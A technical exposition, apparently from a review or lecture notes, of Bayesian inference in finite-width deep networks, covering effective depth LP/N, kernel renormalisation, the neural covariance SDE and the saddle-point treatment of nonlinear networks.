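A draw from the function-space prior is therefore a draw from the Gaussian process multiplied by √s. The labels can affect a finite network's kernel only through the single number s. *Depth induces scale-averaging in overparameterized linear Bayesian neural networks* (2021) describes the posterior as a data-dependent scale mixture of Gaussian-process predictors. With a nonlinear activation function, the output is no longer linear in W_1, so the first step of the argument fails.

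### Conditioning on P examples

For each value of s, the Gaussian conditioning formulas apply with kernel sK. As noted earlier, s cancels in the zero-temperature mean, k·K_D⁻¹y, but not in the variance. The predictive variance is the Gaussian-process variance times E[s|y], and all that remains is to condition s on the labels:

p(s|y) ∝ p(s) · s^(−P/2) · exp(−Pν/2s), with ν = y·K_D⁻¹y/P

The dataset enters only through P and the label ratio ν. If the labels were a draw from the Gaussian process, y·K_D⁻¹y would be a sum of P squared standard Gaussians, so ν would be close to 1. A value of 2 means the squared labels are about twice as large as expected under the prior.

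With one hidden layer, the posterior density of s is proportional to

s^((N−P)/2 − 1) · exp(−Ns/2 − Pν/2s)

Expanding its mean to first order in 1/N gives

E[s|y] ≈ 1 + (P/N)(ν − 1)

For P = 1, this is the one-point result from the previous section. Each additional example adds a term of the same size, so the expansion parameter is P/N, not 1/N.

If P and N are both large, the density has a narrow peak, and we can find E[s|y] by locating it. Setting the derivative of the log density to zero gives

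s² − (1 − P/N)s − (P/N)ν = 0

The table compares the positive solution of this equation with its own expansion in P/N, for ν = 2.

| P/N | First order | Second order | Large-size solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 3.00 | −5.00 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 11.00 | −189.00 | 1.84 |

The first-order formula is good at P/N = 0.1 but gives nearly twice the true value at P/N = 2, where the second-order formula gives a negative variance. Higher orders do not help, because for ν = 2 the power series converges only when P/N is below 3 − 2√2, or 0.17. For ν = 10 the limit is 0.026. The true factor rises smoothly towards ν as P/N increases.

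The infinite-width theorem assumes a fixed dataset, and its conclusion fails when the dataset grows in proportion to the width. If N goes to infinity with P = 2N, the posterior predictive becomes Gaussian again, because the peak in s gets narrower (its standard deviation is about 0.11 at N = 100). But the predictive variance is 1.56 times that of the Gaussian process, so a 90% interval from the Gaussian process would contain only 81% of the network's posterior probability, however wide the network is.

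The Gaussian process's error depends on ν. If the labels are typical of the prior, |ν − 1| is about √(2/P), so the correction disappears as P and N grow together. In a linear network, the Gaussian process is inaccurate only when the overall size of the labels differs from its typical size under the prior.

Label noise makes the algebra longer, but the exact posterior is still easy to compute:

1. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K_D once, which takes a small multiple of P³ operations.
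2. For each s on a grid, compute the Gaussian evidence with kernel sK_D + T·I. In the eigenvector basis this is a sum of P terms.
3. Multiply by the prior density of s, normalise, and average the Gaussian conditioning formulas over s.

The width enters only through the prior density of s, so a network with a million units per layer takes no more computation than one with ten. With noise, s no longer cancels in the mean, and the training inputs don't have to be linearly independent.

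### The formula for any depth

Hanin and Zlokapa (2023), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, solved the noiseless case at every depth. They assume one output and linearly independent training inputs, so P can be at most N₀. Under these assumptions, their result is exact for any dataset and any hidden widths.

We can see where it comes from by asking how y·K_D⁻¹y is distributed under the prior. It equals s times a sum of P squared standard Gaussians, which makes it a product of L + 1 independent gamma variables. The evidence is the probability density of this product at the observed value, times a factor that depends only on the data. The density of a product of gamma variables is a Meijer-G function, defined by an integral along a line in the complex plane:

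G(z; b_0, …, b_L) = (1/2πi) ∫ z^t Γ(b_0 − t) ⋯ Γ(b_L − t) dt

For equal widths, set z = (Pν/2)(N/2)^L. Then

p(y) ∝ G(z; P/2, N/2, …, N/2) / Γ(N/2)^L

E[s|y] = (2/N)^L · G(z; P/2, N/2 + 1, …, N/2 + 1) / G(z; P/2, N/2, …, N/2)

The number of examples appears in the same way as the widths, as if the training set were one more layer with P units.

With one hidden layer, these functions reduce to Bessel functions, and in a few cases to simpler ones. If N = P + 1, the exact factor is √(Pν/N) + 1/N, which is 1.44 for ten examples, eleven hidden units and ν = 2. The large-size solution, given by the quadratic equation, is 1.39, so it is accurate to about 3% even in a network this small. The first-order formula gives 1.91.

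For large P and N at fixed depth, the same peak-finding argument gives a factor of u^L, where u solves

u^L · (u − 1 + P/N) = (P/N)ν

A network with three hidden layers of 200 units, conditioned on 400 examples with ν = 2, has a factor of 1.80, compared with 1.56 for one hidden layer. The first-order formula, 1 + (LP/N)(ν − 1), gives 7 for the three-layer network.

### Effective depth

That first-order formula depends on depth, width and data only through the ratio LP/N, which Hanin and Zlokapa call the effective depth of the posterior. (For unequal widths it is the sum of P/N_ℓ over the hidden layers.) They motivate it by counting degrees of freedom. In a product of L random N × N matrices, only about N/L directions do not shrink towards zero, so LP/N is roughly the number of examples divided by the number of directions left in the prior.

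The effective depth LP/N is also the ratio of two variances. Under the prior, log s has variance of about 2L/N, since each layer contributes 2/N. An estimate of log s from the labels alone would have variance 2/P. The prior therefore almost entirely sets the scale when the effective depth is small, and the labels determine it almost entirely when the effective depth is large.

The exact statement covers networks in which L, P and N all grow, with L/N and P/N going to zero and LP/N tending to a constant λ. The variance factor then tends to e^(λt), where t solves

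(1 + t)·e^(λt) = ν

The following table shows the result for ν = 2. The last column gives the leading term of the log evidence lost per 1,000 examples, compared with the best possible scale.

| Effective depth λ | First order | Variance factor | Log evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 153 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 132 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.45 | 63 |
| 10 | 11.00 | 1.88 | 11 |
| 100 | 101.00 | 1.99 | 1.2 |

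As λ grows, the factor approaches ν. This limiting posterior is special, because it is also the one we get by choosing the prior variance of the weights to maximise the evidence. Hanin and Zlokapa prove that in the large-data limit this choice leads to the same Gaussian posterior at every depth and width, with mean k·K_D⁻¹y and ν times the Gaussian-process variance. (Their theorems state the variance with N₀ − P in the denominator, while their exact formula gives N₀.)

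The training data fix the part of θ that lies in the span of the training inputs. The labels give no information about direction in the remaining N₀ − P dimensions, so the posterior there is the same in all directions, and only the length of that part of θ can be learned. The evidence-maximising posterior sets this length on the assumption that directions outside the span carry as much signal per dimension as those inside it.

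### Limits that do not commute

The value of s depends on how width, depth and dataset size go to infinity. With ν = 2 again, s equals 1 if the width goes to infinity first, and adding layers or examples afterwards doesn't change it. If the width and the number of examples grow together with P = 2N and one hidden layer, s is 1.56. If the depth grows in proportion as well, s is 2, whatever the ratios P/N and L/N. Hanin and Zlokapa argue that earlier work missed much of the role of depth because it kept the depth fixed or much smaller than the width and the dataset size.

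The prior has the same property. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) shows that at fixed depth, a linear network's output at one input tends to a Gaussian as the width grows. If depth grows with width as L = γN, the output's moments tend to those of a Gaussian times an independent log-normal variable. The fourth moment is then 3e^(2γ) times the squared variance. When depth equals width, this factor is about 22, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. If depth goes to infinity at fixed width, s tends to zero in probability, but rare, very large values keep its mean at 1.

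According to *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the two limits of the prior covariance do commute for suitably scaled residual networks, in which each layer adds a small change to its input.

### An argument for depth

The evidence increases with LP/N for any labels with ν ≠ 1. If the width is proportional to the number of examples and c = 1, a network whose depth is proportional to its width has evidence larger by a factor exponential in N than a network of fixed depth. Choosing the wrong ratio of depth to width changes the evidence by only a constant factor. Hanin and Zlokapa present this as perhaps the first principled Bayesian justification for preferring deep networks, but note that it applies to a restricted setting.

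The argument is sound, but the benefit is modest. Depth supplies a vague prior on a single output scale, and a model with no hidden layers could get the same effect from a broad prior on that scale or from maximising the evidence over it. The argument for depth therefore depends on the paper's condition that nobody may adapt the prior to the data. Higher evidence also does not guarantee good intervals on new inputs. If the true function depends less on input directions absent from the training data than on those present in it, a variance matched to the training labels is too large.

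### Integrating one layer at a time

The large-size equation for u is older than the exact solution. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, derived it by removing the layers from the top down:

1. Average over the last-layer weights. This leaves the prior of the hidden weights times the Gaussian evidence of the last hidden layer's kernel.
2. Average over W_L. The result has the same form as before, but with the kernel of the layer below, multiplied by a number u. This number first appears as an integration variable. When N and P are large, a single value dominates the integral.
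3. Repeat down to the inputs. After each step, a power of u multiplies the remaining kernel, and u solves an updated equation.

Once no hidden layers remain, the kernel is u^L·K. The procedure is called back-propagating kernel renormalisation. "Renormalisation" is a physics term for absorbing the effect of removed variables into a changed coefficient. With label noise, the kernel becomes u^L·K_D + T·I, and the equation for u also changes.

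In a wide network, with N > P, random hidden weights already allow an exact fit. In a narrow network, the hidden weights have to change until the label vector lies in the N-dimensional space that the hidden units span. The average inverse of the hidden kernel diverges as P approaches N from below, but u remains smooth at P = N.

The difference does appear when the prior is very broad. When P < N, the predictive variance grows without limit as c increases, as it does for a Gaussian process. When P > N, it levels off at ν/(1 − N/P) times its value at c = 1, where ν is also evaluated at c = 1. For P = 2N and ν = 2, this factor is 4. A narrow network can therefore learn its scale from the labels even if the prior provides no useful information about it.

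Depth can have a similar stabilising effect at finite width. At infinite width with c = 1.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer, so it diverges with depth. If P = N/2, the total factor instead tends to 1.22ν as depth grows. Li and Sompolinsky show that the limit is finite whenever c(1 − P/N) < 1, which holds for every narrow network.

In their simulations, narrowing the network raised the test error in one setting and lowered it in another, and the theory explains both results. The test error is averaged over networks drawn from the posterior, so it equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance. Only the variance depends on the width. With c = 1, narrowing the network raises the variance if ν > 1 and lowers it if ν < 1.

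### Two kernels for one network

Conditioning only rescales K here, but in the previous section it pulled the hidden kernel towards the label similarities yyᵀ. These results are compatible because they describe different kernels, which Baglioni and colleagues distinguish. The empirical kernel is the random kernel Φ, which describes what the hidden layer represents. The effective kernel sK is what remains after averaging over the hidden layers. Both lead to the same predictions, but they are equal only at infinite width.

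Li and Sompolinsky calculated the average of the empirical kernel too. For one hidden layer and c = 1, it is

E[Φ_D|y] = (1 − 1/N)·K_D + yyᵀ/(N·u)

This is the earlier first-order result with an extra factor of 1/u. Each entry of the kernel still changes by only about 1/N, even when P is as large as N. But the matrix yyᵀ/N has an eigenvalue of |y|²/N, which is about P/N for labels of size 1, while the eigenvalues of K_D average 1 if the outputs have prior variance 1. So when P is as large as N, the kernel gains appreciable weight in the direction of the labels.

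### Several outputs and convolutions

With M outputs, a random M × M matrix S replaces the number s. The prior covariance between output a at x and output b at x′, given S, is S_ab·K(x, x′). Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs*, prove that this description is exact if every hidden layer has more than M units. They build S from L independent Wishart matrices Q_ℓ, each with N degrees of freedom and divided by N:

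S = (U_1 ⋯ U_L)ᵀ(U_1 ⋯ U_L), with U_ℓᵀU_ℓ = Q_ℓ

For M = 1, this is the earlier product of chi-squared variables. In the one-layer prior, s has a gamma distribution, so the tails fall off exponentially. The paper identifies this prior with a Student-t distribution, but that would require 1/s to have a gamma distribution. With ten outputs and three hidden layers, the Wishart matrices together contain 165 distinct numbers, whatever the width.

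Conditioning again weights each S by its evidence. S cancels in the mean when there is no noise, as s did, but noise prevents this cancellation, so the labels for one output can change the mean prediction for another.

When N and P are large, Li and Sompolinsky reduce the matrix problem to M scalar ones using the M × M matrix R = YᵀK_D⁻¹Y/P, where the columns of Y are the labels for each output. S has the same eigenvectors as R, and each eigenvalue of R replaces ν in the equation for u. Suppose two outputs each have a label ratio of 1 and the off-diagonal entry of R is 0.5, so R has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. For one hidden layer and P = 2N, the corresponding eigenvalues of S are 1.30 and 0.62, so S has 0.96 on the diagonal and 0.34 off it. The posterior errors of the two outputs at a new input then have a correlation of 0.36, whereas at infinite width they would be independent.

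Convolutional networks allow more than this. Bassetti and colleagues treat one-dimensional signals with n positions, wrapping around at the ends, and a single output. Their random matrices are n × n, with one row for each position, and the kernel is a weighted sum of products of the two inputs at every pair of positions:

Σ_rs R_rs · x_r·x′_s

Here x_r is the vector of input channels at position r, and the weights R_rs come from the L Wishart matrices and the filter size. As the number of channels goes to infinity, R becomes proportional to the identity matrix, so only products of inputs at the same position contribute. At finite width, the labels can give some pairs of positions more weight than others. This changes the kernel's shape and gives an exact form of the weight-sharing effect that Naveh and colleagues found at order 1/N.

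The reduction in size helps less here. The theorem requires more channels than positions. For a signal with 100 positions, each matrix has 5,050 distinct entries, which is too many for a grid, so the formula is more useful for theory than for computation.

Bassetti and colleagues also used their integral to check the physicists' method. For a network with one output, the values of the variables that dominate the exact integral satisfy the same equations that Li and Sompolinsky found. The check assumes that the data-dependent terms in the exponent grow in proportion to P, which Bassetti and colleagues consider reasonable under suitable conditions on the training data.

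### What linearity hides

Linear networks are a misleading guide to the value of feature learning. With one output and exact labels, the mean prediction is k·K_D⁻¹y at every width and depth, so the hidden layers don't improve predictions made with the posterior mean. Through those layers, the labels can change only the stated uncertainty. *Lecture notes* (2026) describes the kernels in the proportional result for linear networks as acting as if only their overall scale had changed. In a nonlinear network, the ratio vᵀΦv/vᵀKv depends on the direction v, so the labels may change which inputs are similar under the kernel, and therefore the mean prediction.

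A linear network with c = 1 also has the same infinite-width kernel at every layer, whereas the ReLU recursion pushes the correlation between any two inputs towards 1 as depth grows. The finding that infinite depth maximises the evidence relies on the kernel not degrading with depth in this way.

The limit of N₀ examples is a further restriction, since a linear function of 784 pixels can fit arbitrary labels on at most 784 images. When P approaches N₀ and the labels are noisy, the interpolating solution becomes very large and the test error diverges, whatever the width or depth. Assuming some label noise in the likelihood prevents the divergence. Li and Sompolinsky suggest relaxing the restriction another way, by passing the inputs through a fixed nonlinear layer and training a deep linear network on the result. Their theory makes no assumptions about the inputs, so it still applies, with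 the kernel of the fixed features in place of x·x′/N₀. The network can then represent nonlinear functions, but training does not change the nonlinear features.

Integrating out even a single hidden layer becomes hard once trained weights feed into nonlinear units, and Li and Sompolinsky do not expect their equations to hold exactly in that case. Effective depth still applies to some extent. Hanin and Jiang describe work on nonlinear networks whose activation functions get closer to linear as depth increases. In these networks, the first correction to the infinite-width posterior is again of order LP/N.

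## Networks as deep as they are wide: a random kernel driven by noise

The exact solution for linear networks holds at any depth, but the results so far for nonlinear networks assume that the depth is fixed or much smaller than the width. If the depth L grows in proportion to the width N, the random kernel Φ stays random instead of converging to a fixed matrix. It follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes a quantity driven continuously by noise. This prior is easy to simulate but much harder to condition on labels, and for nonlinear networks only the first correction to the infinite-width posterior has a formula.

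### Small fluctuations that add up

Consider a single input to a ReLU network with c = 2. Each layer multiplies the kernel by an average over N units, so

Φ^(ℓ+1) = Φ^(ℓ)·(1 + R_ℓ/√N)

where the R_ℓ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 5. At fixed depth, these fluctuations vanish as the network widens. If L grows with N, each fluctuation gets smaller but there are more of them, and their variances add. The variance of log Φ is then about 5L/N, which is 5 when L = N, whether the network has 100 layers or 10,000. The mean of Φ stays where it started, but the median falls to e^(−2.5), or 8% of the mean. Most such networks have very small outputs, and a few have huge ones.

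*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* gives the exact density of the output for a single input, at any finite width and depth. Given the number of active units in each layer, the output has the same distribution as that of a linear network with those widths. The density is therefore a mixture of linear-network densities with binomial weights, plus a spike at zero for networks in which a whole layer is inactive. With ten hidden layers of ten units, this happens in about 1% of networks. Two different inputs usually activate different units, so the argument does not extend to a dataset.

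### Shaped activation functions

Depth causes another problem with two or more inputs because, as noted earlier, the ReLU recursion pushes the correlation between any two of them towards 1. At infinite width, the gap from 1 after ℓ layers is roughly 44/ℓ², or 0.002 after 150 layers. Li, Nica and Roy (2023), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, simulated networks with 150 layers of 150 units and found that the gap closes even faster. The noise in the correlation shrinks as the correlation approaches 1, so a correlation that drifts close to 1 by chance tends to stay there. In the limit, the network gives the same output for all inputs of the same length, so it cannot fit different labels for them.

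The remedy is to make each layer almost linear, which researchers call shaping the activation function. For a smooth function φ with φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) = 1, the shaped version is a·φ(h/a), with a large. For tanh this is approximately h − h³/(3a²). A shaped ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − 1/a. The constant c also changes slightly, so that a unit whose input has variance 1 passes on the same variance.

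The factor a has to grow at the right rate. In a single layer, the nonlinearity changes the kernel by an amount of order 1/a², because the terms of order 1/a cancel by symmetry. Over L layers the total is of order

C = L/a²

so a must grow as √N if L grows as N. For a ReLU network with a = √N, the slope for negative inputs is 0.9 at a width of 100 and 0.99 at a width of 10,000. Li and colleagues prove that this is the only rate that works. If a grows more slowly, the correlations in a ReLU network jump to 1 at once, and if it grows faster, the limit is a linear network.

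### The neural covariance SDE

With this shaping, the layer number becomes a continuous time t = ℓ/N. The kernel starts at K₀(x, x′) = x·x′/N₀ and follows

dΦ = (N/a²)·b(Φ) dt + Φ^(1/2) dB Φ^(1/2)

until t = L/N. The last term is the accumulated noise from averaging over finitely many units. B is a symmetric matrix of Brownian motions, with variance t off the diagonal and 2t on it. The noise term is the same for every activation function, including a linear one. The nonlinearity enters only through the drift b, which for the shaped ReLU is

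b(x, x′) = (1/2π)·√(Φ(x, x)·Φ(x′, x′))·[ √(1 − ρ²) − ρ arccos ρ ]

Here ρ is the current correlation between the two inputs. The drift is zero at ρ = 1, so it does not change the variance of any single output and only makes the inputs more similar. Two orthogonal inputs of variance 1 gain correlation at an initial rate of 1/(2π), or 0.16, per unit of C. Because the layers are nearly linear, the variance of log Φ for one input is 2L/N instead of 5L/N.

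For smooth activation functions, the drift depends on φ″(0) and φ‴(0). The variance V at a single input drifts at a rate, per unit of C, of

[ ¾φ″(0)² + φ‴(0) ]·V(V − 1)

For tanh the bracket is −2, which pulls V back towards 1. If the bracket is positive, a value of V above 1 grows faster and faster, and Li and colleagues show that it can become infinite at a finite depth. The softplus function log(1 + eʰ) is unstable in this sense unless one first shifts its input by at least log(7/4), or 0.56. (The paper prints log(5/4), but its own derivatives give 7/4.)

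Li and colleagues compared the SDE with 8,192 random shaped ReLU networks of width and depth 150. The SDE closely matched the networks' distribution of the final correlation between two inputs. The corresponding infinite-width equation has the same drift but no noise, so it predicts a single value and misses the wide, skewed spread. These results are good evidence that the SDE describes the prior, but the networks were not conditioned on labels.

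### What conditioning requires

The posterior predictive depends on the prior only through the average of exp(−½ vᵀΦv), which we need for every vector v with P + 1 entries. Let S = vᵀΦv. The equation for Φ gives

dS = √2·S dW + (N/a²)·vᵀb(Φ)v dt

where W is an ordinary one-dimensional Brownian motion. The strength of the noise depends on Φ only through S itself. In a linear network b = 0, so the equation for S is closed, and its solution at the last layer is

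S = vᵀK₀v · exp( −L/N + √(2L/N)·G )

with G a standard Gaussian. The random factor is log-normal and has the same distribution for every v. Conditioning therefore reduces to the Gaussian formulas with kernel sK₀, followed by a one-dimensional integral over s, as in the exact linear solution. The correlations in a linear network's kernel fluctuate as well, but this does not matter for the predictions, which depend only on the distribution of vᵀΦv for each v separately.

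With a nonlinearity, the equation for S is no longer closed, because the drift vᵀb(Φ)v depends on the individual entries of Φ and not only on S. To find the average for even one v, we have to track the joint distribution of all the entries. With 100 training inputs and one test input, there are 5,151 distinct entries, far too many to solve for the distribution numerically on a grid. We would then still have to integrate over p. Li and colleagues write that computing or sampling the conditional distributions is "not straightforward".

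### Weighting simulated kernels

Simulation seems to make the posterior computable. As Apollonio and colleagues did for heavy-tailed priors, we can draw many kernels from the prior, here by simulating the SDE up to t = L/N, and weight each kernel's predictions by its evidence. As the number of draws grows, the result converges to the limiting model's posterior, apart from error due to the time step. The simulation is also quick. Li and colleagues point out that the time step must be small compared with L/N but need not shrink as the network widens. They used steps of 0.01, so a network with L = N takes 100 steps at any width, each requiring around P³ operations.

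The trouble, as before, is that a few kernels carry almost all the weight when P is large. For small L/N and T = 0, we can estimate how unequal the weights are. Over a short time, the noise changes the training block of the kernel by √(L/N)·K_D^(1/2) G K_D^(1/2), where G is now a symmetric matrix of Gaussians. With u = K_D^(−1/2)y, the log evidence changes by approximately

½·√(L/N)·( uᵀGu − tr G )

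For labels typical of the prior, |u|² is about P, and the variance of this expression is about LP²/2N. This variance is P/2 times the effective depth LP/N, so it grows with P even if the effective depth is fixed.

If the log weights are roughly Gaussian with variance σ², M draws are equivalent to about M·e^(−σ²) equally weighted draws. At LP/N = 0.1, the fraction e^(−σ²) is roughly 0.7% for 100 examples and 2 × 10⁻²² for 1,000. With L = N, this loss probably starts at a handful of examples.

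This waste is avoidable in a linear network because most of the variation in the weights comes from features of Φ that average out, leaving only the number s. No such reduction is available for the nonlinear SDE. A Markov chain that gradually changes the noise driving the equation might do better than independent draws, but it would have to repeat the simulation at every step.

### A cubic activation function

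An expansion in LP/N avoids simulation. Hanin and Zlokapa (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, worked one out for the activation function

φ(h) = h + ψh³/3L

Shaped versions of tanh and other odd functions have this form, with higher powers of h too small to matter. A negative ψ makes the function flatten like tanh. The derivation identifies the leading terms without proving bounds on the rest.

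They compute averages of products of kernel entries by following each product down through the layers. They draw the product as a graph in which an edge joins the two inputs of each entry. At each layer, the cubic term adds a loop at one of the inputs with probability of order 1/L, and the loop multiplies the product by that input's squared length divided by N₀. Finite width also makes two edges exchange endpoints with probability of order 1/N, as in the re-pairings of Wick's theorem. Many loops can accumulate over L layers, but exchanges are rare when L is much smaller than N. The first-order term therefore requires only graphs with a single exchange.

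With no exchanges, the result is the infinite-width kernel, which is the inner product of the rescaled inputs

x_ψ = (1 − 2ψ|x|²/N₀)^(−1/2) · x/√N₀

This kernel changes the lengths of the inputs but not the angles between them. For ψ = −½, an input with |x|²/N₀ = 1 has prior output variance 0.5, and one with |x|²/N₀ = 4 has variance 0.8. If all inputs have the same length, the kernel is a multiple of the linear kernel, so the accumulated nonlinearity has very little effect at this order.

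The first correction depends on the data. If the rescaled inputs are nearly orthogonal, Hanin and Zlokapa find that the posterior is the same as that of a deep linear network trained on those inputs. The posterior differs only if the inputs are concentrated in relatively few directions. For such data, they assume that the jth largest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance falls off as j^(−γ) with γ > 1, and that the labels lie along the kth eigenvector.

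At zero temperature, finite width then shifts the predictive mean by an amount proportional to ψ²·LP/N. This shift is equivalent to using a new kernel that stretches or shrinks each input according to how much it overlaps with the high-variance directions of the training inputs. Such a shift cannot occur in a linear network. When the label ratio ν is small, the new kernel depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, so this is not feature learning in the sense used here.

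Greater effective depth raises the evidence in this model only if γ < 2 and k is much smaller than P^(1/γ). With 10,000 examples and γ = 1.5, the labels must lie along a direction whose index k is much smaller than 464. Depth therefore helps when the inputs are not too concentrated and the labels follow one of their main directions.

Hanin and Zlokapa also add label noise to the linear case (ψ = 0). For noise variance up to order P^(1−γ), or about 0.01 in the example above, both the evidence and the test error are best near zero temperature, where the network fits the noise exactly, and both improve as LP/N increases. The test error improves only because the posterior variance shrinks, since depth leaves a linear network's mean prediction unchanged at zero temperature.

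### A proof, and a sum of two parts

Hanin and Jiang justify the expansion more rigorously by starting from the SDE. They prove that for a fixed dataset and T > 0, the evidence and the posterior predictive of a shaped network converge to those of the SDE as L and N go to infinity with L/N fixed. Given that the kernel converges, the proof is short. The function exp(−½ vᵀΦv) lies between 0 and 1, so its average converges for every v. The factor exp(−½T|p|²) then lets them take the limit inside the integral over p. The proof covers the shaped ReLU and smooth activation functions for which the variance cannot become infinite. They also show that the change from one layer to the next converges, which justifies applying derivatives of the SDE's evidence to real networks, which have whole numbers of layers.

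For large P they keep LP/N fixed and choose a² = N/(ωP), where the constant ω sets the strength of the nonlinearity. The accumulated nonlinearity is then C = ω·LP/N, so it grows in step with the effective depth. Differentiating the average with respect to λ = LP/N at λ = 0 gives

exp(−½S₀)·[ S₀²/4P − (ω/2)·vᵀb(K₀)v ], with S₀ = vᵀK₀v

The first term comes from the noise, as in a linear network, and the second comes from the drift, as in an infinitely wide network. Both are polynomials in p multiplied by a Gaussian, so Wick's theorem gives the remaining integral for any P. To first order, the log evidence of the nonlinear network therefore changes by the sum of the changes in those two solvable models, since the noise and the drift affect each other only at second order.

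The same holds for the posterior predictive. Let K be the infinite-width kernel of the shaped network, which solves dK/dC = b(K) starting from K₀. At zero temperature and for large P, the posterior predictive is Gaussian to first order, with

mean = k·K_D⁻¹y

variance = [ K(x₀, x₀) − k·K_D⁻¹k ]·[ 1 + (ν − 1)·LP/N ]

The mean equals the infinite-width kernel's prediction. The labels affect the variance through the same factor as in a linear network. The nonlinearity thus changes which inputs are similar, independently of the labels, and the labels change only the overall scale. A single kernel with these properties reproduces the predictions but not the evidence.

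This seems to contradict the shift in the mean that Hanin and Zlokapa found in 2024, probably because the two papers scale the nonlinearity differently. The 2024 paper keeps ψ fixed as LP/N becomes small. In the 2026 scaling, a shaped tanh corresponds to ψ = −C, which is proportional to LP/N, so a shift proportional to ψ²·LP/N is third order in LP/N and too small to appear in a first-order formula. If this explanation is right, a network needs substantial accumulated nonlinearity before finite width changes its mean prediction.

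### When depth raises the evidence

The linear part of the first-order change never lowers the evidence. With A = K₀,D + T·I, where K₀,D is the block of K₀ for the training inputs, it raises the log evidence per unit of LP/N by

(1/4P)·[ y·A⁻¹K₀,D A⁻¹y − tr(K₀,D A⁻¹) ]²

At zero temperature this is (P/4)(ν − 1)². The kernel part can be positive or negative, so more depth may make a nonlinear network better or worse.

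Hanin and Jiang work out the sign for training inputs that are nearly orthogonal and have equal lengths. Suppose that |x|²/N₀ = 1 and T = 0, so that ν is the average squared label, and let m = (Σ_μ y_μ)²/P. For the shaped ReLU, greater effective depth raises the evidence to first order if

¼(ν − 1)² + (ω/4π)·(m − ν) > 0

The drift makes all inputs more alike, which helps when most labels share the same sign. If positive and negative labels cancel, m = 0 and the nonlinearity makes greater depth less favorable. For random labels with mean zero, m equals ν on average, so the second term has no consistent sign.

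Suppose there are 1,000 examples, half labelled √2 and half −√2. Then ν = 2 and m = 0, and the condition becomes ¼ − ω/2π > 0, so depth raises the evidence if ω is below π/2, about 1.57. For ω = 1 and LP/N = 0.1, the linear part adds 25 to the log evidence and the kernel part subtracts 16, for a net gain of 9. For ω = 2, the kernel part subtracts 32, so depth lowers the evidence. If the labels are ±1, then ν = 1 and the linear part vanishes, so depth lowers the evidence for any ω.

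For tanh under the same assumptions, the kernel part is ω(1 − r)(ν − 1) per example, where r = |x|²/N₀. It is zero when r = 1, so depth never lowers the evidence to first order there. If r is below 1, the drift increases the prior variance, which raises the evidence when the labels are larger than expected.

### How far the first-order formula reaches

The criterion gives the slope of the log evidence at LP/N = 0, and for the shaped ReLU, extrapolating from this slope is inaccurate once P is large. In the numerical case, with ω = 1 and LP/N = 0.1, C is 0.1, and the infinite-width equation raises the correlation between every pair of inputs from 0 to 0.0157. Because all 1,000 inputs share this small correlation, one eigenvalue of the kernel matrix rises from 1 to 16.7. For the kernel part, the Gaussian evidence formula then gives a loss of 9.5 instead of 16. For the linear part, the earlier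 table gives a gain of 21 instead of 25. If the two parts are still additive, the true net gain is about 12.

More data does not remove the discrepancy in the kernel part. At a fixed small LP/N, the largest eigenvalue keeps growing in proportion to P. With balanced labels and ν = 2, the loss tends to half of what the first-order formula predicts, which would move the threshold for ω from π/2 to about π. The order of limits matters. Hanin and Jiang let L and N go to infinity at fixed P, expand in LP/N, and only then make P large. They cite earlier work suggesting that the limit is the same when L, N and P grow together, but they do not prove it. An odd function such as tanh avoids the discrepancy in the kernel part, because its drift leaves orthogonal inputs orthogonal.

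Both papers also require fewer training examples than input dimensions (P < N₀), so that K₀ is invertible on the training inputs. This restriction is less natural for nonlinear networks than for linear ones, because a nonlinear kernel can be invertible for many more examples. Hanin and Zlokapa describe the case P > N₀ as an open problem. Neither paper compares its formulas with sampled networks.

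The expansion also covers networks that are unusually wide for their depth. In the numerical case, LP/N = 0.1 and P = 1,000 imply a width 10,000 times the depth, such as ten hidden layers of 100,000 units with a slope of 0.9 for negative inputs. A network as deep as it is wide has LP/N = P, so even a few training examples put it outside the range of a first-order formula.

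## As many training examples as neurons: nonlinear networks

First-order expansions in LP/N also fail in the more ordinary case of a network with a few layers and about as many training examples as units per layer. The natural limit here is the proportional one, in which P and N grow together at a fixed ratio. In this limit, deep linear networks have an exact solution, but deep nonlinear networks do not. If the kernels of a nonlinear network fluctuate in roughly the same way as those of a linear one, a similar calculation gives its posterior approximately.

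### A saddle point instead of an expansion

Suppose we can write the evidence as an integral over a single number q,

Z = ∫ exp( −(N/2)·S(q) ) dq

where S stays of order one as N and P grow. At N = 200, a value of q where S is 0.1 above its minimum contributes e^(−10) times as much as the minimum itself. The integral therefore comes almost entirely from a narrow peak around the minimum q*, and we can replace posterior averages with their values at q*. This is the same peak-finding argument as for linear networks. Its usual name is the saddle-point method, and physicists call S the effective action. An expansion in 1/N starts from the infinite-width value, q = 1, and adds small corrections. The saddle-point method finds the minimum wherever it is. It works for several variables too, as long as their number stays fixed while N and P grow.

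### One hidden layer

The kernel identity requires the average of exp(−½ vᵀΦv) for every vector v. With one hidden layer,

vᵀΦv = (1/N) Σ_j g_j², with g_j = √c · Σ_μ v_μ φ(h_j(x_μ))

The sum in g_j runs over the inputs for a single hidden unit j, and different units are independent. Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, treat each g_j as a Gaussian with mean zero. Its variance is vᵀKv, where K is the NNGP kernel, so averaging over the N units gives

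E[ exp(−½ vᵀΦv) ] ≈ (1 + vᵀKv/N)^(−N/2)

We would get exactly the same function if Φ were equal to qK, with q the mean of N squared standard Gaussians. The nonlinear network thus behaves like a linear one whose kernel has been replaced by its own NNGP kernel. The effective action is

S(q) = q − log q + (1/N)·[ log det(qK_D + T·I) + y·(qK_D + T·I)⁻¹y ]

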